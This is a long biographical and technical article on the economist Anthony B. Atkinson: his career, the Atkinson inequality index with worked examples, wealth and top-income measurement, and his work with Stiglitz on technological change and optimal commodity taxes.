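# Anthony B. Atkinson: Career and Work of an Economist of Inequality

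## Atkinson's career, from Cambridge to Nuffield College

Sir Anthony Barnes Atkinson (4 September 1944 – 1 January 2017), known as Tony, was a British economist who studied the distribution of income and wealth and what governments can do to change it. Economists know him best for the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality; for his work on taxation with the American economist Joseph Stiglitz; and for *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (2015), a book of fifteen proposals. He held chairs at Essex, University College London, the London School of Economics (LSE), Cambridge and Oxford, and headed Nuffield College, Oxford, for eleven years. He also worked for statistical offices, parliamentary committees and international bodies, often on what they should measure and how.

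### Hamburg, Cambridge and the first book

Atkinson grew up in north Kent and left school at seventeen to work for IBM. He enjoyed the job but left within a year to volunteer for nine months at a hospital in a deprived area of Hamburg. Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018) write in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, the British Academy's memoir of him, that those months had an important effect on his outlook and the course of his life. He then went to Churchill College, Cambridge, to read mathematics, already planning to switch to economics after the first year.

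In interviews, Atkinson tended to start the story of his interest in inequality with a book. He told Parramore, in *So What Can We Do About Inequality*, that this interest had led him to study economics, and he then immediately mentioned *The Poor and the Poorest*, a study of poverty in post-war Britain by Brian Abel-Smith and Peter Townsend. That study came out on Christmas Eve 1965, when he was already in his third year at Cambridge, so it cannot have drawn him into the subject. His time in Hamburg came earlier. He had probably also begun to doubt a view he described in Prospect's *Inequality and what can be done about it*, which many people held, that the welfare state, full employment and rising wages meant distribution was no longer a pressing question.

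Cambridge taught economics as one system, without separating the study of single markets from that of whole economies, and required every student to own the "Blue Book" of UK national accounts. Atkinson had weekly supervisions with Johannes Graaff and then with the theorist Frank Hahn. He also went to the lectures of James Meade, who led a Cambridge tradition of using economic research to work out what governments should do. Hahn also asked Stiglitz, a visiting Fulbright scholar, to supervise Atkinson. Stiglitz recalls in Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, that Atkinson was his first student and that they became co-authors almost immediately.

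After graduating, Atkinson spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on an exchange that Hahn had set up. He worked as a research assistant to the growth theorist Robert Solow and first encountered econometrics, the statistical side of economics. In 1967 he returned to Cambridge as a fellow of St John's College. He planned a doctoral thesis on developing economies split between agriculture and manufacturing, but he turned to other questions and never did a PhD, which was common in Britain then. In one of his first articles, from 1969, he criticized growth theorists for describing where an economy would end up while ignoring how long it would take to get there.

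*The Poor and the Poorest* was one of the few books Atkinson had packed for America. He admired it but felt that it left out what to do about the poverty it had found. His own first book, *Poverty in Britain and the Reform of Social Security* (1969), took up that question. To answer it, he needed a way to work out what a reform would do before anyone enacted it, which Abel-Smith and Townsend had not needed. In 1968 he built a tax-benefit model, a computer program that applies the rules of a proposed tax and benefit system to data on incomes. He fed it published tables from the income tax records and ran it on the most powerful computer in Cambridge, an IBM System/360 at the Institute of Astronomy. Each run took 24 hours. He cycled out every evening to collect the results and often found a coding error.

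The book also looked at why benefits failed to reach people who were entitled to them. Many never claimed means-tested help, which goes only to people below a set income, so entitlements overstated what the poor received. Atkinson did not think that paying everyone the same basic income would solve the problem either. John Hills, an LSE specialist in social policy, lists Atkinson's reservations in Aaberge and colleagues: a uniform payment ignores differences in need, some people would lose more generous benefits, the taxes to fund it might weaken the incentive to work, and it would save less in administration than its supporters claimed. Atkinson was still working on these objections in 2015. Poverty was an unfashionable subject for an economist in the 1960s, but Meade took an interest, and Brian Reddaway, another Cambridge economist, commented on a draft and stressed to him the importance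 of checking where data came from.

While finishing the book, he also wrote "On the measurement of inequality" (1970), much of it on a boat on Lake Ohrid in Yugoslavia. In it he argued that no index of inequality is purely statistical, because each one implies a social welfare function, a rule for judging how good an entire distribution of incomes is. This is true even of the familiar Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where all incomes are equal, to 1, where one person has all the income.

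### Essex, London and a new journal

In 1971 Atkinson and his friend Christopher Bliss both left Cambridge for full professorships at the University of Essex. Atkinson was 27, very young for a chair then or now. He later said that Essex gave him "more freedom to develop things", especially his teaching. His Cambridge teachers had also argued for their views with a fervour he disliked, and Brandolini and colleagues suspect this was another reason he left. He came to regard his own views about economics, though not his moral principles, as "tentative and open to revision". At Essex he taught public finance to graduates and gave a course on inequality that became a textbook, *The Economics of Inequality* (1975). He left in 1975 according to the memoir, but in 1976 according to Academia Europaea's *Curriculum Vitae*, his own list of posts. Both sources give 1976 as the start of his next job.

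Atkinson was the driving force behind the *Journal of Public Economics*, which was founded around the time he moved to Essex. Public economics is the study of taxes, public spending and other government policy, and of how households and firms respond to them. It barely existed under that name at the time, and its predecessor, public finance, dealt mainly with institutions. According to Stiglitz, nobody had yet analysed the economics of the public sector systematically, although governments in most rich countries accounted for about a third of national income. Atkinson's opening editorial in the first issue of April 1972, co-signed by Stiglitz, Martin Feldstein and Leif Johansen, defined the journal's scope as "all aspects of government policy" of interest to economists inside or outside government. It soon became the leading journal in the field, and he edited it until 1997, for most of that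 time with Nicholas Stern. *Lectures on Public Economics* (1980), the textbook he wrote with Stiglitz, became the basis for graduate courses in the new field.

From 1976 to 1979 he headed the Department of Political Economy at University College London. He joined the Royal Commission on the Distribution of Income and Wealth in 1978, but Margaret Thatcher's government abolished it after taking office the following year. "We were sacked," he told Stern in a 2016 interview excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist (2018). Official statistics on income distribution also stopped in the 1980s, and from the early 1990s he pressed for their return. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had published nothing on income distribution for twenty years when he reported to it in 1995 with Lee Rainwater and Timothy Smeeding.

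Atkinson moved to the LSE in January 1980 as Tooke Professor of Economic Science and Statistics, and stayed for twelve years. He soon became chairman of STICERD, a research centre that the economist Michio Morishima had founded there in 1978. (Atkinson's CV dates his chairmanship 1981–87, while LSE (2017) has 1980–88.) He brought public money for a programme called "Taxation, Incentives and the Distribution of Income", which he directed with Stern and Mervyn King, later Governor of the Bank of England. Research councils at the time normally funded single projects, but this programme ran for a dozen years. It aimed to combine current policy questions, modern theory and data on actual households, which economists usually kept apart. Atkinson also set up a programme on the welfare state, which grew into the LSE's Centre for Analysis of Social Exclusion.

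Atkinson and John Micklewright examined the rules on unemployment benefit in 1980s Britain and identified seventeen kinds of cut, not counting any changes to the headline rates. Few people had noticed most of them, and an economist who modelled the benefit as a simple payment to people out of work would have missed them all. Atkinson also advised the House of Commons committees on the Treasury in 1982–83 and on social services from 1988 to 1990.

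Atkinson was president of the Econometric Society in 1988, the European Economic Association in 1989, the International Economic Association from 1989 to 1992 and the Royal Economic Society from 1995 to 1998. As president of the Royal Economic Society, he gave an address called "Bringing income distribution in from the cold", on how far economists had let the subject drift from the centre of their work.

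### Warden of Nuffield

Atkinson returned to Cambridge in 1992 as Professor of Political Economy and a fellow of Churchill College, expecting to stay until he retired. He left after two years. Brandolini and colleagues say only that "he did not feel at home" and that the wardenship of Nuffield became available. The Warden is the head of Nuffield, a small Oxford college for graduate students in the social sciences.

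Tributes to Atkinson as Warden are warm but give few details. STICERD (2017) described his ability to lead institutions as perhaps less recognised, and a former Nuffield student remembered feeling "cared for and nurtured". The best evidence of what the job involved is Nuffield College's *Annual Report* for 2003–04, his second-to-last full year. He chaired five of the college's committees, on strategy and resources, personnel, welfare, investment and equality, and sat on several more. The college had 76 students, the same number as ten years before, but the number of women had risen from 26 to 47 and the number of students from the UK had fallen from 32 to 22. In his letter to members, Atkinson noted alongside these changes that the permanent fellowship remained "overwhelmingly male". It is impossible to tell how much of the change among students was due to him, since a governing body runs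 an Oxford college and the Warden is one member of it.

Money was a constant concern. Nuffield received nothing from the state's university funding council and relied very largely on an endowment of about £100 million, which had lost value in the stock market fall that ended in 2003. The college launched an appeal for studentships in 1999, and by 2004 it was asking former members for regular gifts, because American foundations were paying less and students were arriving with more debt. In his letter, Atkinson defended the college by pointing out that by 2004 it had lasted 67 years, longer than the 62 years between the first car made by Lord Nuffield, who endowed it, and the collapse of British Leyland, as his car business had become.

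He kept up his research and his outside work throughout. From 1997 to 2001 he sat on the Conseil d'Analyse Économique, which advised the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin. In 2001, when Belgium held the presidency of the European Union, its government asked him to lead a report on how to monitor poverty across the member states. The Belgian social affairs minister was a former student of his. That year EU leaders adopted a set of indicators that drew heavily on the report. Atkinson knew that many economists would dismiss published indicators as cheap talk. He answered that other governments reviewed each country's figures every year, and that a rise in poverty was "more than mildly embarrassing" for the country concerned.

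The largest of these commissions came in December 2003, when the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked him to review how the national accounts measure government output. State schools do not sell their lessons, so statisticians cannot value them by their sale price, as they can a shop's goods. Statisticians usually added up what the government spent on a service, adjusted for changes in wages and prices, and counted the result as its output. Measured this way, productivity, which is output divided by inputs, cannot change. If a school system takes on 5% more teachers and buys 5% more of everything else, its recorded output rises by 5%, regardless of how much the children learn.

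In his 2005 report, Atkinson rejected the assumption that outputs equal inputs "in such a major part of the economy", partly because it hid what public services contribute to private growth. The ONS had already begun to count some outputs directly, and his task was to set the principles for a second generation of estimates. Direct counting can also mislead. Stern, then at the Treasury, gives the example of measuring a fire service by the number of fires it attends, which makes a brigade that prevents fires appear to produce less. Atkinson therefore asked statisticians to allow for the quality of a service as well as its volume.

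The United States still measured government output by inputs, and Atkinson told Stern that this difference in method explained about half of the gap between recorded British and American growth rates. Walter Radermacher, a former head of the EU's statistical office, writes in Aaberge and colleagues that the review strongly supported the European discussion of the issue. The EU's 2013 accounting rules later required direct measurement of output in health and education.

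Atkinson stood down as Warden on 31 August 2005, according to the college's notice, reproduced by the University of Cambridge (2003). Some reference works give 2006, possibly because his successor, Stephen Nickell, took office on 1 September 2005 but had interim arrangements until June 2006 so that he could finish his term at the Bank of England.

### Later posts and the World Bank commission

He spent 2006–07 at the Paris School of Economics and then took a chair at Oxford. When he turned 65 in 2009, the retirement law of the time forced him to give up the chair, to his chagrin. He was a visiting professor at Harvard from 2009 to 2011, and in 2010 he returned to the LSE as Centennial Professor, a part-time post he held until his death. From the start of 2012 he was also president of the Luxembourg Income Study, a database that makes household incomes comparable between countries. He had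 supported it since its first conference in 1985, and its director found him an entirely hands-on president who helped with budgets, staffing and persuading reluctant statistical offices.

Britain knighted him in 2000 for services to economics, and France made him a Chevalier de la Légion d'Honneur in 2001. The University of Oxford's *Sir Tony Atkinson* (2017) dates the knighthood to 2001, but the memoir and his CV both give 2000. Some reference works also call him a CBE, a lower British honour. He probably never held it, since his CV does not list it and the Nuffield Foundation's *Report & Financial Statements 2004* prints "CBE" after the names of three of his fellow trustees, one of them a knight, but not after his. In 2016 he shared the Dan David Prize with François Bourguignon and James Heckman. Newspapers tipped him more than once for the Nobel Prize in economics, but he did not win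 it.

By then he was seriously ill, and had taken on another official review. Some accounts date the World Bank's Commission on Global Poverty from 2013, but the Bank economist Francisco Ferreira, writing in Aaberge and colleagues, says that the Bank's chief economist, Kaushik Basu, asked Atkinson to lead it in June 2015. A problem with prices prompted the request. To count the world's poor, the Bank converts incomes with purchasing power parities, exchange rates that allow for the lower cost of many services in poor countries. Statisticians re-estimate these every few years from new price surveys. The 2005 round had made poor countries look poorer than economists had thought, and the 2011 round made them look richer. Poverty counts that shift for reasons unconnected with anyone's life are hard to defend, and later in 2015 world leaders adopted a target that depended on them, the end of extreme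 poverty by 2030.

The commission had 24 members, but Atkinson wrote its 232-page report alone. It came out in late 2016, with a launch in Oxford that November, and made 21 recommendations. Atkinson advised the Bank to keep the extreme poverty line at $1.90 a day, to keep using the 2011 price comparisons until 2030, and in the meantime to adjust the line in each country only for that country's own inflation. He kept the $1.90 line because it had "acquired an independent political status", without claiming that it was the right number. But the Bank adopted newer price comparisons in 2022, with a line of $2.15, and again in 2025, with a line of $3.00.

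Much of the rest of the report concerned errors that no exchange rate can correct. Household surveys leave out some groups of poor people, and censuses miscount others. Surveys in different countries may define consumption differently, and some national price indices are weak. Atkinson wanted the Bank to publish its figures with an estimate of total error that included these problems as well as sampling error, which is all the usual margin of error covers.

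He also asked it to report other measures of poverty next to the $1.90 count, among them one he had devised with Bourguignon in 2000. Their idea was that a person in a richer country needs more money to do the same things. Looking for work may take a bicycle in one place and an internet connection in another. They set each country's poverty line at whichever is higher, a fixed sum *z\** or a fraction *k* of the country's average consumption *μ*:

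*z* = max(*z\**, *kμ*)

In the poorest countries the fixed sum applies, because survival comes first. Once average consumption exceeds *z\**/*k*, the line rises with living standards. If *k* were one third, the relative line would replace the $1.90 floor once average consumption passed $5.70 a day. Later researchers modified the formula, and by 2017 the Bank planned to start publishing a version of it in 2018.

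Atkinson thought that a global count of the poor should include rich countries as well as poor ones, and he was writing a book that set out from first principles how to measure poverty in both. He died before finishing it, and it appeared in 2019 as *Measuring Poverty Around the World*, fifty years after his first book.

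## Measuring inequality: the Atkinson index and the historical record

Atkinson's 1970 paper built on *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (Dalton, 1920), an article by Hugh Dalton, an LSE economist and later Chancellor of the Exchequer. Dalton argued that unequal incomes matter because of "the resulting loss of potential economic welfare", just as uneven rainfall matters to a farmer because it reduces the crop. He rejected the idea that economists should measure the spread of incomes as biologists measure the spread of a physical characteristic.

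Dalton assumed that everyone gets the same welfare from a given income and that each extra pound adds less than the one before. Total welfare is then highest when all incomes are equal. He measured inequality as the ratio of that maximum to the welfare people actually have. He also proposed the principle of transfers as a test for any index. If a richer person gives money to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two, measured inequality should fall. Some common measures fail this test. The average distance of incomes from the mean, for instance, stays the same if a government taxes people just above the mean to pay for "additional comforts for millionaires".

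Dalton's own ratio has a different flaw. Take four people with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 60, and let each person's welfare be the natural logarithm of their income. Welfare under equality is then 1.063 times actual welfare. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare score in every distribution doesn't change any comparison between distributions, but it lowers the ratio to 1.015. The ratio therefore depends on where the welfare scale starts, which nobody knows.

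Atkinson removed the problem by measuring the loss in units of income. He defined the equally distributed equivalent income as the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. Adding 10 to every score does not change this income.

Corrado Gini, the Italian statistician behind the Gini coefficient, had objected to Dalton in 1921 that his own work and that of his colleagues measured the inequality of incomes, not of welfare. Rolf Aaberge points out (in Aaberge et al.) that Atkinson was measuring the inequality of incomes too, since he defined social welfare directly on incomes and did not add up individual happiness. Unlike Gini, Atkinson wanted economists to state the social welfare function behind an index. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969, and Atkinson was careful to say that he learned of them only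 after a journal had accepted his own paper.

### Building the index

Suppose there are *n* people with incomes *y₁* to *yₙ* and a mean income of *μ*. The index takes three steps.

Each income first gets a social value, *u(y)*, and social welfare is the average of these values. The function *u* rises with income but flattens as income grows, so a pound is worth more to a poorer person than to a richer one. The second step is to find the equally distributed equivalent income, *yₑ*, whose social value equals that average. Because *u* flattens, *yₑ* is below the mean unless all incomes are equal. The index is the proportional gap between the two:

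*A* = 1 − *yₑ*/*μ*

The last step is to choose *u*. Atkinson wanted the index to stay the same if all incomes rose by the same proportion. With welfare defined as an average, this leaves only one family of functions, *u(y)* = *y*^(1−ε)/(1−ε), which becomes the logarithm of *y* when ε is 1. The equivalent income is therefore

*yₑ* = [average of *y*^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

or, when ε = 1, the geometric mean of the incomes.

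The number ε measures inequality aversion. Atkinson explained it with a thought experiment, which Schwartz and Winship set out for sociologists in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*. One person has twice the income of another and gives up a dollar for the poorer person, but some of it gets lost on the way, perhaps in administration. The transfer is worth making if at least 2^(−ε) of the dollar arrives. If ε is 0.5, about 71 cents must arrive. If ε is 1, half is enough, and if ε is 2, a quarter. If ε is zero, the whole dollar must arrive, because a person with no inequality aversion cares only about total income.

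In the table below, two societies of four people have the same mean income, 30.

| Incomes | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 60 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 8, 28, 34, 50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

With ε = 2 and incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 60, the average of 1/10, 1/20, 1/30 and 1/60 is 1/20, so the equivalent income is 20. The mean income is 30, so the index is 1 − 20/30, or 0.33. By this standard, the society would be no worse off if it gave up a third of its income and shared the rest equally.

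At the two lower values of ε, the second society is more equal. At ε = 2 it is less equal, because its poorest member has 8 instead of 10 and that difference now outweighs the others. The ranking changes at an ε of about 1.35. The Gini coefficients, 0.33 and 0.28, also rank the second society as more equal. A reader who saw only those would not know that the ranking depends on a judgement.

### When all the judgements agree

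Sometimes the value of ε does not affect the ranking. To find out when, Atkinson used the Lorenz curve, a graph of the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of the population. In the first society the poorest quarter has 8.3% of the income and the poorest half has 25%. In the second, the figures are 6.7% and 30%. The second curve starts below the first and then crosses it.

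Atkinson proved that if two distributions have the same mean and one Lorenz curve is nowhere below the other, every function *u* that rises and flattens ranks the distribution with the higher curve at least as high as the other. This includes functions outside his own family. If the curves cross, some of these functions rank one distribution higher and some the other. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, show that one curve is nowhere below another exactly when a series of payments from richer to poorer people could turn the lower distribution into the higher one. In the first society, moving 10 from the richest person to the second poorest gives incomes of 10, 30, 30 and 50. The new curve is nowhere below the old one, and by Dalton's principle the change does not increase inequality.

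The September 1970 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, which published Atkinson's paper, also included one by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz on when one gamble is riskier than another. The two papers have the same mathematical structure. A cautious gambler dislikes a wide spread of outcomes just as someone averse to inequality dislikes a wide spread of incomes, and economists have since applied results from each field to the other.

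The Lorenz result would be of little use if curves usually crossed, and in the data they did. Atkinson tried his index on 12 countries around 1950, with figures that Simon Kuznets had collected, and as Creedy notes in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (2021), their ranking varied substantially with ε. Schwartz and Winship worked through the same data and found that the curves crossed in 50 of the 66 possible pairs. These are their results for five of the countries:

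| Country | Share of poorest 20% | Share of richest 5% | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 1951–52 | 5.4% | 20.9% | 0.122 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| United States, 1950 | 4.8% | 20.4% | 0.130 | 0.242 | 0.420 |
| Sweden, 1948 | 3.2% | 20.1% | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.540 |
| India, 1950 | 7.8% | 33.5% | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.397 |
| Mexico, 1957 | 4.4% | 37.0% | 0.251 | 0.401 | 0.550 |

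India's richest 5% had a much larger share of income than America's, but so did its poorest fifth. India is more unequal than the United States when ε is below about 1.75 and less unequal when ε is higher. Sweden moves from seventh most unequal of the 12 countries at ε = 0.5 to second most unequal at ε = 2, just behind Mexico. Kuznets had asked whether developed countries were more equal than poor ones, and the answer depends on which part of the distribution one cares about.

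Atkinson looked for ways to settle more of these cases without choosing ε. In *More on the measurement of inequality*, written in 1973 but not published until 2008, he examined what one can still conclude when the curves cross. He used third-order stochastic dominance, which in effect adds the assumption that a transfer matters more the lower in the distribution it takes place. This settles some comparisons but leaves others open, including the one between the two societies of four people.

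### Choosing ε

Using the Gini coefficient also involves a choice about how to weight incomes, so it does not avoid the objection that nobody can say what ε should be. As Creedy points out, the Gini's social welfare function weights incomes by rank. In a population of 100, a pound to the poorest person counts 100 times as much as a pound to the richest, however large the gap between their incomes. Most people who quote a Gini do not know that they have chosen these weights. In Kuznets's data, the Gini ranked countries in much the same way as the Atkinson index with ε between about 0.55 and 0.95. There may be good reasons to prefer rank weights, and later theorists gave them a justification that Aaberge finds as convincing as Atkinson's.

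Researchers have also tried to estimate ε. Schwartz and Winship report that early studies, which asked people how well off they felt at different incomes, gave values of 0.5 to 0.75, while Nicholas Stern's 1977 review of consumer behaviour found values from 0 to 10, concentrated around 2. More recent estimates are closer together. *The marginal utility of income* (2008), by Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, gives 1.26, based on surveys of happiness in more than 50 countries. In 2019, Ben Groom and David Maddison estimated about 1.5 for Britain. The British Treasury's 2022 guidance on public spending uses 1.3 to weight gains to different income groups, which implies that a transfer from someone with twice the recipient's income is worth making if at least about 41% of it reaches the recipient.

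These studies estimate how fast the benefit of extra money declines as a person gets richer. This is the right number for a utilitarian, who wants the largest total of individual welfare. Amartya Sen credited the 1970 paper with reviving a "basically utilitarian perspective", but LIS's *Inequality and economics* (2017) notes that nothing in Atkinson's formulation requires that perspective. Someone who gives priority to the worst off for reasons of justice could accept an estimate of 1.3 and still choose a higher ε. The practical answer is to publish the index at several values of ε, so that readers can see whether the choice affects the result.

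The Atkinson index also assumes that only proportional differences in income matter, so changing ε does not cover every disagreement. Brandolini (2015), in *Gini vs. Dalton*, recounts Kolm's example of the wage settlement that ended the French general strike of May 1968. All pay rose by 13%, and the radicals felt cheated because, in Kolm's figures, a labourer on £80 a month gained about £10 while an executive on £800 gained about £100. An equal percentage rise leaves the Atkinson index unchanged, whatever the value of ε. Atkinson's counterexample was the British sailors who objected in 1931 to losing a flat shilling a day because it took a larger proportion of their pay than of the officers'. Both complaints seem reasonable, but no single index can accommodate both.

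Creedy regrets that, fifty years on, the index remains largely confined to specialist literature while the Gini dominates public debate. The US Census Bureau and the United Nations Development Programme are exceptions. The Bureau reports the index for household incomes at ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, all well below the recent estimates. The UNDP has used it since 2010, with ε = 1, to lower countries' scores for health, schooling and income according to how unequally each is distributed. At that value a single zero income would make the equivalent income zero and the index 1, so statisticians have to replace zeros before calculating it.

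### Wealth from the records of the dead

Choosing ε carefully does little good if the data leave out the rich. Britain has never had an annual wealth tax, so no official register shows what living people own. In *Distribution of Personal Wealth in Britain* (1978), Atkinson and Alan Harrison instead used British records of what people leave when they die.

Atkinson and Harrison used the estate multiplier method, which treats the people who die in a year as a sample of the living. If one in fifty men of a certain age dies, each of their estates represents fifty living men with similar wealth. Among people aged thirty, perhaps one in a thousand dies, so one rich person's death can distort the total. The rich also tend to live longer, so ordinary death rates would undercount them, and Atkinson and Harrison used lower rates for the wealthy. They also had to estimate the wealth of people whose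 estates were too small to appear in the records. Wealth that the rich had given away or put in trust before they died was harder to trace.

They found that the richest 1% of adults in England and Wales owned about 61% of personal wealth in 1923 and about 32% in 1972. The share of the next 4% rose slightly over the same period, from about 21% to 24%. This difference does not appear in figures for the top 5% as a whole.

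### Top incomes from tax records

Household surveys are poor at recording the highest incomes, because very few people have them and those who do often decline to take part. Tax records include these incomes and go back much further. Kuznets used tax records for the United States in 1953. Thomas Piketty, a French economist whom Atkinson had mentored, did the same for France in a 2001 book, and Atkinson published a British series in 2005.

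To find the top 1%'s share of income, researchers divide the group's income, taken from tax tables, by an estimate of everyone's income, usually derived from the national accounts. The tables give only the number of taxpayers in each income bracket and their total income, so researchers have to estimate where the top 1% begins. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto described the pattern they use in the 1890s. Among high incomes, the number of people above an income *x* is roughly *k*/*x*^α, which means that the average income of everyone above *x* is α/(α−1) times *x*. If the top 1% begins at four times the mean income and α is 2, the group's average income is eight times the mean and its share is 8%. If α is 1.5, the average is twelve times the mean and the share is 12%.

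Pareto thought that α hardly varied between times and places, and concluded that inequality depended more on human nature than on how a society organised its economy. The long series contradict him. In Atkinson's figures, the top 1% in Britain received about 19% of income in 1918, about 6% in the late 1970s and about 13% in 2000. Part of the later rise may come from a break in the series in 1990, when Britain began taxing married couples as two individuals instead of one unit.

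Atkinson and Piketty edited two volumes of such studies, in 2007 and 2010, together covering 22 countries. Brandolini and colleagues describe the series as a joint undertaking, but the two men drew different conclusions from it. According to LIS, Atkinson was wary of any single theory of inequality and saw a sequence of episodes where others looked for a long-run trend, a reading he later used to argue that rising inequality was not inevitable. The *Chartbook of Economic Inequality* (Atkinson and Morelli, 2014) presents evidence on incomes, earnings and wealth side by side for 25 countries over more than a hundred years. When he died, Atkinson was extending the top-income series to former colonies.

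These shares also affect the standard measures. If a survey omits the top 1%, the true Gini is approximately *S* + (1 − *S*)*G*, where *S* is their share of all income and *G* is the Gini for everyone else. With *G* at 0.40, a rise in *S* from 10% to 20% raises the overall Gini from 0.46 to 0.52, a large change that the survey would miss.

### The dispute over American top incomes

Economists now disagree about how much the top 1%'s share of American income has risen. The early series counted only income that people reported on tax returns, which is about 60% of US national income. The rest includes untaxed benefits from employers, profits that companies keep and income that people hide from the tax authorities. In *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman assigned all national income to individuals. They found that the top 1% received about 11%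 of pre-tax income in 1980 and 20% in 2014. After taxes and government spending, the 2014 figure was about 16%.

Gerald Auten, of the US Treasury, and David Splinter, of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, repeated the exercise with different assumptions in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024). They estimate that the top 1% received about 11% of pre-tax income in 1962 and 14% in 2019. After taxes and transfers, they estimate that its share in 2019 was about 9%, little different from the early 1960s.

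Much of the gap between the pre-tax estimates comes from how they allocate unreported income. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assigned unreported business income largely in proportion to reported business income, much of which goes to the rich. Auten and Splinter used audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, and so assigned more of it to people lower in the income distribution. Piketty, Saez and Zucman reply that this gives too little to the top, and random audits do tend to miss offshore accounts and complicated partnerships, which rich people use most. The after-tax estimates also differ in how they allocate government spending on things like defence and schools. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign it in proportion to income, while Auten and Splinter assign part of it equally per person, which lowers the top share.

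The Congressional Budget Office, which uses its own method, gets figures between the two. Both sides find that the top share of pre-tax income has risen since 1980, but they differ widely on how much of the rise remains after taxes and transfers. Better audits could narrow the disagreement over hidden income, but any estimate that includes military spending would still have to assume who benefits from it.

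## Work with Joseph Stiglitz on technology and taxation

Atkinson and Stiglitz wrote together for about fifteen years, until Stiglitz left England in 1979. Most of their joint work was about taxes, and much of it put inequality back into theories that had assumed it away. Their first joint article, though, was about inventions.

### Localised technological change

In "A New View of Technological Change", published in the *Economic Journal* in 1969, Atkinson and Stiglitz argued that technological change is localised. People get better at a job by doing it, and what they learn applies to the technique they are using and perhaps to similar ones. Atkinson and Stiglitz therefore found it implausible that an invention would raise output by the same proportion whether a factory had one machine per worker or ten, as growth theorists in the 1960s usually assumed.

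Suppose a worker makes 20 units a day with one machine, 40 with five and 60 with ten. An invention then raises output with ten machines by a quarter.

| Machines per worker | Output before | Output after, standard view | Output after, localised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| 10 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

In a country where a worker costs £8 a day and a machine £4, the cheapest method is to use one machine per worker, which costs 60p a unit. On the standard view, the invention cuts this to 48p. If the change is localised to the ten-machine technique, the country gains nothing, because that technique still costs 64p a unit there. In a country where a worker costs £24 a day, factories already use ten machines per worker, and their costs fall from £1.07 a unit to 85p. Atkinson and Stiglitz pointed out that the newest technology may therefore do little for poor countries.

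The technique a country uses today also affects what it will use later. Without the invention, practice might still gradually raise output with one machine from 20 units to 30 in the low-wage country. If wages there then rise to £24, a unit costs 93p with one machine and £1.07 with ten, so factories keep using one. A country with the same wages but without that experience would use ten. A firm that always picks the cheapest technique may also miss one that would have improved more with use.

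Atkinson and Stiglitz applied the same reasoning to deliberate research. A laboratory can work on any technique, but "the resulting knowledge is specific to one particular process", so someone must decide which technique to improve as well as how much to spend. Atkinson returned to that decision in 2015 and treated it as a matter for governments.

In *Localized and Biased Technologies*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2014) called the article "ahead of its time" but found its explanation of technological progress incomplete. Atkinson and Stiglitz relied mainly on learning by doing, whereas rich countries lead in technology because their firms and governments pay for research. Economists in 1969 had no good way to model such research. If a firm can choose better technology as well as more workers and machines, doubling everything more than doubles its output, and the usual theory of competing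 firms no longer holds. Around 1990, economists solved the problem by treating inventors as separate businesses, each with a monopoly on its own new machine.

Learning by doing and paid research can lead to opposite predictions about what happens when skilled workers become scarce. If techniques improve only through practice, those that need skilled workers will improve more slowly because fewer people are using them. But with paid research, if firms cannot easily replace skilled workers, inventors can profit by making each one more productive. Acemoglu's models support the second prediction when replacement is difficult and the first when it is easy.

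Acemoglu also applied the 1969 idea to the debate about whether machines destroy jobs. Optimists point out that employment has grown through 200 years of disruptive inventions. Acemoglu argued that this record would be a poor guide to the future if past inventions improved techniques that raised the demand for workers and current ones improve techniques that do not. He raised this as a possibility, without evidence that such a shift had happened. He thought the article's ideas might matter more in the next fifty years than in the last fifty, though he acknowledged that many later models with similar features had not built on it directly.

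### Ramsey's rule and the 1972 paper

Taxes on goods cost consumers more than the revenue they raise, because people switch away from things they would have preferred to buy. In 1927 the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to raise a given sum with the smallest such loss. Stiglitz's *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* explains his rule that the taxes should reduce purchases of every good by the same proportion. This can require a subsidy. In Ramsey's example, a sugar tax reduced purchases of damsons, a sour plum, so much that the government had to pay a "bounty" on them.

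Ramsey's rule puts the highest taxes on things people cannot do without. Suppose a 1% rise in price reduces purchases of bread by 0.25% and of perfume by 2%. To reduce both by 10%, the government has to tax bread at about 40% and perfume at about 5%. Atkinson and Stiglitz found this deeply disturbing. Some policy economists were taking up Ramsey's analysis at the time, and it also seemed to justify the way monopolies such as the telephone company AT&T set their prices.

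Ramsey had assumed that everyone was identical. But if people were identical, a government would have no reason to tax goods, because it could charge everyone the same fixed sum without distorting their choices. Real governments avoid this because a cleaner would pay as much as a banker. They tax goods because people are unequal, so a theory of such taxes has to take inequality into account.

Atkinson and Stiglitz did so in 1972. In the simplest case, production costs are constant and the price of one good does not affect demand for another. The best tax, as a share of the good's price, is then

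*t*/*p* = (1 − *g*)/*e*

where *e* is the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *g* is the social value of an extra pound to the people who buy the good, relative to a pound of government revenue. If everyone is identical, *g* is the same for every good, and a value of 0.9 gives Ramsey's rates of 40% and 5%. But if poorer people buy most of the bread and richer people most of the perfume, *g* might be 0.98 for bread and 0.7 for perfume. The tax on bread then falls to 8% and the tax on perfume rises to 15%.

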